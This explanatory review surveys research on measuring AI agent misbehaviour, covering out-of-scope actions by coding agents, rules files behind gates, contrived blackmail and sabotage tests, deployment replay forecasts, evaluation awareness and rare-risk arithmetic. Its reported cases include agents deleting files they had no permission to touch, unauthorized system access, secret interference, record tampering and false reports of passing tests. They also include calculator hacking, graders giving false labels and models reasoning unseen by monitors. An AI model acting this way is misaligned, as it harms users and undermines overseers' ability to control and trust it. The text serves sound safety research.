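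With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope, compared with 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. The researchers then added a sentence or so to each request, naming the environment, the owner and usually the project that the agent was allowed to touch. In 384 reruns, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Zero in 128 reruns per product is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

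How precisely the original request identified its targets made a large difference.

| How the request identified its targets | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| By one ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| By a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| By a range, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

The percentages are the share of requests in which the agent proposed at least one out-of-scope action, with 32 requests in each group. Naming the target almost eliminated these proposals. Agents in real use receive both precise and vague requests.

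Not all of this is clearly bad behaviour. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the researchers recorded, 132 broke only rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A careful human colleague might have guessed that other people's files were off limits, or asked. But an agent that deletes them has misread a vague request, which is quite different from blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced.

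Automatic approval also failed often without the scope statements. Claude Code's auto mode approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that reached it, and the similar checkers in Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80%. When the researchers added the scope statements and showed the checkers the same actions again, the approval rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% to 26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. Auto mode did much better in Anthropic's own trial, but the commands there were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a stale file looks routine without information about who owns it.

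These scope statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong. The style of a scope statement may matter less than its content. *ScopeBench* (2026) compares a terse, casual statement of limits with a formal one and reports no significant difference in how often agents broke the limits.

### A rules file behind a gate

Developers can also put limits in an instruction file. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word file of this kind on four coding agents with their permission prompts turned off. The agents worked on small programs for tasks such as payments and scheduling. Some had the rules file, some had no file, and some had a neutral file of about the same length.

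Dhuri also built situations that tempted three of the agents to exceed a limit. In one, requests through the approved route to a service were refused, but an older route marked "do not use" would have worked. In another, the agent could find a powerful access token that its task didn't require. For these situations, the rules file had an extra line about the relevant limit. A gate, built from ordinary software with no model, blocked and recorded forbidden requests.

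Dhuri had planned to test the agents both with and without the rules file, and to run each version once behind the gate and once without it. Because of a script error, these agents always ran behind the gate wherever there was one. Dhuri found the error afterwards and reports it prominently. The records therefore show how often these agents tried to take a forbidden action, but not how often they would have succeeded without the gate.

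With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in only three of 45 runs with no file and two of 45 with the rules file, and the gate stopped every attempt. All five of these runs used the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The numbers are too small to show whether the rules file helped. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in seven of 45 runs. This rate is higher, but those runs differed in both the file and the gate, so the difference cannot be attributed to either one alone.

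One smaller result hints that the rules file had an effect. In all five runs of one situation without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, it never succeeded in using one, although the gate blocked one attempt. Dhuri intends to test this again with more runs.

The file's clearest effect was unintended. One line required an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, for payment requests and anything else a caller might retry. Another required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex applied the first line to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned. As a result, it averaged only 67.7% on Dhuri's hidden tests, compared with 99.0% when it had no file. For each of the other agents, the rules file made a difference of less than 2.5 points.

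In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that its work was complete and all tests passed, while more than half of the hidden tests failed. The tests Codex had written for itself did pass, and it had followed a reasonable reading of the file, but an evaluator who saw only the hidden test results might call this lying. Two ordinary instructions that conflict can lead to an apparently dishonest report without any goal, threat or temptation.

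Dhuri built the programs, wrote the tests and judged the results alone. Dhuri also ran each combination only once, so the score for Codex doesn't show how often it would read the file this way.

### The software and the model

Changing the scaffold can matter more than changing the prompt's wording. Qu and colleagues ran the same models in four coding agents, including OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask whether it should continue. The table shows how often each combination of model and agent was overeager in the 500 scenarios.

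| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most overeager of the three models in Claude Code and the least overeager in Codex CLI, so a ranking of models from one scaffold may not hold in another. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the others, so doing less work does not explain its low rates of overeager behavior.

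Qu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the agents handle permission. This is plausible, but each scaffold also has its own system prompt and tools, and the experiment didn't vary these separately. The researchers turned off permission checks in Claude Code, so its figures are for an agent in something like bypass mode. They also left out OpenHands runs that exceeded the time limit.

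The automated scoring also adds some error. In a sample of 50 runs, the software flagged 25 as overeager, and human reviewers agreed with only 19 of those flags. Most of the disagreement came from a faulty check in one kind of scenario. The rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, but a faulty check applied to every agent can't easily explain a gap as wide as 27.7% to 1.1%.

The choice of model can matter just as much when access stays the same. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where an agent can reach credentials and files that it isn't supposed to use. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 used such credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was in a test,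 so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

### Do the scenarios force the result?

Critics of tests like *Agentic Misalignment* argue that their design forces the result. A real employee who faced dismissal could complain to a manager, ask for time or simply accept it. If a scenario removes those options and gives the model a compromising email, blackmail is almost the only move left, and the model may just be continuing the story. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism and, according to Fortune (2025), emphasized that its tests limited the models' choices to make them act in certain ways.

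Designers also search for scenarios that elicit misbehavior. Lynch and colleagues describe doing this and warn that their scenarios often include details tailored to the models they were testing at the time. In one scenario, an agent objects to an AI experiment that its team has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorization in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs. But the researchers had developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a slightly different version might have led another model to misbehave instead.

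Defenders reply that the tests are meant to show what a model can do under pressure before someone gives it the authority to do it outside a test. A developer who learns of a failure this way can measure it and train against it, as Anthropic did with blackmail. Defenders can also point to the attack on Shambaugh, which Lynch and colleagues describe as a real-world warning sign.

The word "force" is also too strong, because the same scenario can lead to very different outcomes. Newer Claude models never blackmail anyone in the same blackmail scenario. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to help hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13 of 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the founder's investors without permission.

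The experiment with graders tests the objection more directly, because the researchers repeated it with the option to formally decline to label the transcript, instead of having to choose between "compliant" and "non-compliant". The table gives the share of wrong labels when an honest label would help train away the refusals.

| Grader | Two labels only | With an option to decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
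| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% |

The critics are largely right about this case, since most of the wrong labels disappeared once the models had an acceptable alternative. Whether an agent can decline, or stop and ask someone, is therefore one of the most important things to record about a real deployment. Many agents can do this. Claude Code regularly stops to ask questions, and in Dhuri's test with the powerful token, agents asked a person before taking the destructive step in more than half the runs, even though nobody was there to answer.

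Even with the option to decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false label in about a quarter of calls. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the Claude graders' false-label rates fell to 3.3% or less. The remaining false labels are hard to attribute to a forced choice, because the models could decline and usually did.

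## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company with records of real conversations can estimate how often a new model will misbehave by giving it those conversations instead of invented scenarios.

OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. The fullest account is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026), which reports tests of it on models in the GPT-5 series.

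### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about ticket prices at a museum, got an answer, and then asked what a family of five would pay. OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 would handle conversations like this before releasing it. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick a user message at random from recent conversations, here the question about the family, and keep everything up to that point.
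2. They remove GPT-5.2's reply and anything after it, and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades each new reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the two rates.

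When a real conversation is replayed with a new model, the model writes only the last reply, and the earlier turns stay as they were. GPT-5.4, for example, might have answered the first question so fully that the user never asked the second, and the replay would miss this. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not improve noticeably.

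Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, the predicted and measured rates will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or poor work, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. All 20 are rare. The most common in GPT-5.4's real conversations, presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise, occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 replies.

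### Forecasts of large changes

OpenAI already had a set of tests called Challenging Prompts, which it uses in launch decisions. OpenAI chose these real prompts because earlier models had responded to them badly. The study's main comparison is therefore between two ways of choosing real prompts, not between real conversations and invented scenarios.

A developer deciding whether to release a model will want to know which problems will get worse. In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 at one of three releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the selected hard prompts did so in seven. The same kind of content can appear up to three times, once for each release.

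The gap is less impressive because three of the six misses for the hard prompts concern extremist content. The models gave no unsafe replies to those prompts, so the tests predicted no change, which counts as a miss. Extremist content is also so rare in practice that GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 represents about four replies in the sample. Without extremist content, replay was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the hard prompts in seven. In the 14 cases where rates changed less, replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

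Replay also estimates how often a behavior will occur, which is harder to predict than whether its rate will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 the forecast would be 15 or about 7. Errors were generally within a factor of two to five. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the rates range from a few per 100,000 to several hundred, so any forecast that predicts far more invented facts than extremist propaganda will correlate strongly with the real rates.

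### The case for assuming no change

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the prediction that replay would beat this forecast, and it didn't. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a clear win would need p < 0.05).

Replay had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is encouraging, but developers can't sort categories this way before release because they don't yet know which rates will change.

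The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
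| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did best on lying about tools, where the rate tripled, almost exactly as it predicted. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but that rate rose. The registered score depends on how improbable the actual count would be if the forecast were right, so large errors on common behaviours dominate it. These two categories nearly cancelled out in the score, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

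Williams and colleagues revised their GPT-5.4 predictions after the model's release, although OpenAI's summary describes the predictions as preregistered. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, it replaced them with forecasts from improved software. It then corrected two errors after seeing the results. In the comparison with the hard prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the original forecasts, 0.006 for the replacements and 0.047 after the corrections. The forecasts made before the release therefore did not clearly beat either alternative. The team published all three versions and cautions against treating the last one as confirmation. Both corrections made its method look worse, which is some reason to trust the rest of its figures.

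### Calculator hacking

In the museum example, the model has to multiply and add ticket prices, and it has a browser tool for searching the web. A model that engages in calculator hacking does the arithmetic by entering it into the browser tool, then behaves as if it had searched the web. The total may well be correct, but the user could easily think it came from the museum's website.

OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, at the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The automated audit finds it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance, although the researchers ran that simulation when they already knew about the behaviour. Calculator hacking is the only new kind of misalignment they know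 of in ChatGPT during these releases, so the audit has had only one success, on a fairly common behaviour.

Replay predicted that calculator hacking would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, which would have made the problem look nearly solved. The rate instead rose to 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were unchanged, any difference from the real rates must come mainly from the replay software. This difference explains most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. If the software had matched ordinary use perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves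 ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this.

The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding that a model's behaviour can change a great deal from one scaffold to another. A habit of misusing a tool is especially likely to change if the tool works differently. A realistic test therefore needs the right software around the model as well as real conversations.

Rates also change without a new model. For a typical category, they varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt while a model was in use may explain some of this variation, so a forecast can become outdated when an operator edits the system prompt.

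### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognizes that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2.

| Conversations | A detector labelled them a test | The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | The model reasoned about grading or oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
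| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The detector, a separate copy of GPT-5.2, read each finished conversation and classified it as real use or a test. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

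This measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but the question may never come up during the task. The next column of the table records how often GPT-5.2's reasoning stated that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The detector recognized every SWE-Bench run as a test, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while working on one, which makes sense because SWE-Bench measures coding ability.

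The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests in that group. That test, which gives a model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.2 voiced suspicion in 43.7% of those 6,000. It never did so in eight of the other tests. A scenario about a safety evaluation brings evaluations to mind, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to scheming tests in general.

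The last column covers what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. It can do this without judging whether it is being evaluated. In separate samples of real use, OpenAI's staff manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies.

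Measures based on written reasoning can miss reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one test of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of training and release. The model may have begun behaving well for better reasons, or it may only have stopped writing such reasoning down. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

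Real and replayed conversations match closely partly because both start from the same kind of text. The match is also evidence that the replay software adds no obvious clue that a conversation is a replay. However, this evidence comes from GPT-5.2, and newer models may be more likely to flag a conversation as artificial.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

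The 96% for Mythos 5.2 comes from a test, where the suspicion was correct, while the 0.018% for GPT-5.2 comes from real use, so comparing them does not show how much suspicion has risen. GPT-5.2's 26.8% in scheming tests is a fairer comparison, but the models, scenarios and methods of measurement all differ. The 96% also does not show how often Mythos 5.2 would suspect a test in an ordinary conversation.

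Anthropic has looked for the same thing in the model's internal activity, which can reveal awareness that the model doesn't state. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is reasonable because suspicion makes test results misleading only if it changes what the model does, and a developer needs to know the direction and size of that change to correct for it.

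AISI's findings also matter for the graders in a replay, which read the model's reasoning to judge, for example, whether it believed what it told the user. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. If future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a replay could make them look more honest than they are.

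### Conversations that the study left out

The main study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, as well as employees' conversations, Temporary Chats and any conversation with an attached file.

Without API traffic, the sample lacks most of the system prompts and tools of companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. It would include neither an insurer's claims agent nor a programmer's overnight session in Codex. The forecasts for the 20 categories therefore describe how a model behaves as a consumer chatbot, mostly under OpenAI's own instructions. They are weak evidence of how often the same model would exceed its authority with a different prompt and access to a database.

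A provider could replay API traffic in the same way if its agreements with customers allowed it, and an operator could replay its own records before switching to a new model. Either would need a safe way to handle tool calls.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat because a single session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the files and services they used have often changed since. Researchers could give the new model live tools, but an unreleased model might then cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

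In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The original model was GPT-5.4, and the new one was GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 made a tool call, another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote the output the tool would have returned.

In the session about failing tests in auth.ts, if the new model runs `npm test` at the same point as the old one did, the simulator could return the recorded result. If the model opens a file that the old one never read, the simulator could look in a copy of the project from that day, where it could also run harmless commands. If the model tries to post a message to the company's chat system, the simulator could use past examples of such calls to write a plausible confirmation, without sending the message. It could also read from live services, but not write to them.

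These aids made simulated sessions much harder for GPT-5.4 to tell from real ones. Given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so it may have overlooked flaws that a different model would notice. The sessions also came only from traffic for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, which probably favours the simulator.

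The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The replays with GPT-5.5 predicted that it would be more misaligned in most categories. The researchers do not report how that forecast compared with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release, so the evidence concerns how realistic tool simulation is more than how well it predicts behaviour.

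Their account also doesn't explain how the simulator handles permission prompts. If the new model asks to delete something that the old one left alone, there is no record of how the user would have answered. A simulator that always approves would probably produce more damage than real use, and one that always refuses would probably produce less. The sessions also came from a single company, so even a perfect replay would not cover the variety of settings elsewhere.

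### A version that outsiders can run

Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who let them publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer OpenAI models write the last reply, and compared the results with OpenAI's private records.

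The old conversations in WildChat worked better than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at roughly its real rate when tested on WildChat, although the original conversations came from models that predate the behaviour. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have less of a given fault were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to settle a close comparison.

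Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a grader needs to know how sure the model was.

Predictions from WildChat are much less accurate for behaviour that resembles an agent's work. For six categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the average error was about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that average, since 95% of all the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11. Still, the weakness is to be expected, because replaying these conversations can't show what a model would do after an hour of tool calls and a refused command. About two-thirds of the sampled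 conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. For those eleven, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

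The judge might favour OpenAI's models, and repeating the exercise with o3 as the judge doesn't remove that concern, because OpenAI also made o3. But such a bias would more naturally make the two rankings disagree, so it doesn't easily explain why they agree so closely.

Models rank surprisingly similarly in ordinary chats and contrived audits. One explanation is that the same tendencies shape a model's behaviour in everyday conversation and when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as invented facts and excessive compliance. They don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, a good overall score on a contrived audit may only mean that a model is more reliable in ordinary ways, and anyone worried about blackmail or sabotage would need to look at the results for those behaviours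 separately.

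## Estimating real-world risk from a contrived test

A replay of ordinary conversations will rarely include the conditions of a blackmail test, and the test doesn't measure how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary conversations. Estimating risk from either one takes only simple arithmetic, but most of the inputs are unknown.

Start by dividing all of a model's sessions into kinds of context, such as short chats, supervised coding, and overnight coding with approvals turned off. Let s be a context's share of all sessions and r the rate of the behaviour within that context. Then:

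overall rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

A contrived evaluation measures one r. It gives neither the s that goes with it nor any other term in the sum. Expected harm needs one more quantity, h, the average harm that a case does in that context after any safeguards have acted:

expected harm per session = s₁r₁h₁ + s₂r₂h₂ + s₃r₃h₃ + …

### An example with invented figures

Suppose people run 100 million sessions a day with a model. In a contrived evaluation, the model sabotages its user's work in 80% of runs, and the conditions of that test arise naturally in one session in 10 million. The model also deletes a file it should have left alone in 0.01% of ordinary sessions. These figures are all invented.

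| Context | Sessions a day | Rate | Cases a day | Harm per case | Harm a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like the test | 10 | 80% | 8 | $1,000,000 | $8 million |
| Ordinary | About 100 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | $100 | $1 million |

The ordinary fault, deletion, is 1,250 times as common as sabotage, although its rate is 8,000 times lower. Sabotage is the greater risk if one act does more than 1,250 times as much harm as one deletion, which here means more than $125,000.

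Very different distributions of harm can also have the same average. An average of $100 per deletion could mean that every deletion wastes an hour of someone's time, or that 999 deletions in 1,000 do no harm and one destroys work worth $100,000.

The least certain number in the table is the one-in-10-million share. If it could be anything from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the sabotage could happen from about once every 12 days to 800 times a day. Rerunning the test until the 80% figure is accurate to a percentage point would barely narrow that range. Spending a few days searching real records for the test's conditions would probably narrow it much more.

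### Which evidence supplies which term

| Term | Best evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of use (s) | A provider's or operator's own records | Outsiders can see that a setting exists, but not how often it occurs or what it occurs with |
| Rate (r) | Contrived evaluations for rare contexts, replays for common ones | Small changes in wording or scaffold can move the rate a lot |
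| Harm before safeguards act (part of h) | Incidents, and what the agent's permissions let it reach | Published incidents favour visible harm, and the worst outcomes may never have happened |
| Chance that safeguards fail (part of h) | Trials of human and automated reviewers | Trials often use obvious dangers |

For ordinary chats, replay usually came within about a factor of two of the real rate, so r is easier to estimate for common contexts. The share is harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as the context.

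Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the open internet.

Anthropic's staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they thought a model could have reached the internet. They found three incidents, or about two per 100,000. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR, they noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found the same four incidents, or about one per 120 million, and nothing else as serious.

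The relevant rate is how often misbehaviour occurs in hacking tests accidentally connected to the internet, and neither figure measures it. One partner company built all the tests involved, so that rate is presumably far higher than two per 100,000. The wide search also started by looking for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, so it would have missed misbehaviour that left no such signs.

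The total number of runs is clearer for AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5. This time the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so this range applies only to an unusual context.

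### What zero cases can establish

Suppose a developer checks a million randomly chosen sessions and finds no sabotage at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from just under 3. If a check of a million sessions finds no cases, the rate could still be about 3 per million, or 300 cases a day at 100 million sessions a day. The invented sabotage occurs eight times a day, so a random million sessions would contain no case of it 92% of the time.

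Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their replays have this limit, since a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million (the chance is a little under 10%). They also preregistered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would appear in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic, and their later audit found none. That is reassuring about common faults, but a fault just below the threshold could still occur nearly 3,000 times in every 100 million replies.

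The bound is also too low if the check misses cases. If a grader catches only half of them, finding none in a million sessions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per million. The bound also applies only if the tested sessions come from the same mix as the ones the developer cares about.

Three per million is an upper bound, and a best guess would be lower. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count to avoid estimates of exactly zero, which turns no cases in a million into about 0.5 per million. The two figures differ by a factor of six, so when a developer "estimates" the rate of a rare behaviour, readers need to know whether the number is an upper bound or a best guess.

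### Forecasting from near misses

A session that ends well can still show how close it came to ending badly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such evidence to forecast behaviour that never appeared in testing.

Each prompt has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or sometimes calculate it directly from the model. Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability and a few have a much larger one. The largest probabilities grow fairly regularly as prompts are added. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the absolute value of the highest probability's logarithm by about the same factor.

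Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer tries 1,000 system prompts. The tenth-worst prompt produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the worst does so 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the logarithm shrinks in size by a third between the worst 1% of prompts and the worst 0.1%. If each tenfold increase in prompts cuts it by another third, the worst of 10,000 prompts would have a logarithm of −3.1, a probability of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 would have a probability of about 13%. The developer would then expect one of 100,000 operators' prompts to produce the behaviour in about one session in eight, although no prompt in the test went above 1%. The real method fits a line through the ten highest values instead of using two.

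Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

In a second experiment, closer to real deployment, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer, made from a small sample of prompts, were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead the model to give the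 bad answer were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts in the sample instead of only the worst.

Choosing a bad answer in a quiz is quite different from taking the same action with real tools, as Jones and colleagues warn. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, with at most 1,000 times as many deployment prompts as test prompts. The method can therefore estimate the worst result across many more prompts of a kind the developer has already sampled, but it can't reveal kinds of context that the sample lacks. If the sample consists of contrived scenarios, the method would forecast the worst result in a larger set of contrived scenarios.

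Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as another way to find rare failures. A developer oversamples the contexts where failures seem likely, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves an agent that has just had a command refused. If a developer tests 100,000 of those sessions and finds no attempt to get around the refusal, the bound is 30 per million within that context, but only 0.03 per million across all sessions. A random sample would need about 100 million sessions to reach the same bound. The developer has to guess the right context first, however.

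### Reasons to worry about a context that is rare today

**Attackers can create the context.** The share s measures only how often the context comes up by itself. A trick that works once in 1,000 tries is about 99% likely to work at least once in 5,000 tries. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk from many attempts could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failure as real ones would. An outside attacker can plant text in a web page or bug report that an agent will read, but usually can't rewrite the operator's system prompt or turn off its permission prompts. The possibility of attack is therefore a strong reason to take a test seriously if the trigger is something the agent reads, but a weak one if the test depends on a strange system prompt.

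**Operators can adopt the invented test's conditions widely.** If a vendor put them into a default that covers one session in 1,000, the eight cases a day would become 80,000, with no change in the model. This is the most convincing of the four reasons because vendors already make changes like this. OpenAI put a line about working around constraints into every Codex session with a particular approval setting, and Anthropic moved most new Claude Code sessions into auto mode with a single decision. But a vendor would have to include the whole combination that produces the behaviour, and one suggestive line may do very little on its own.

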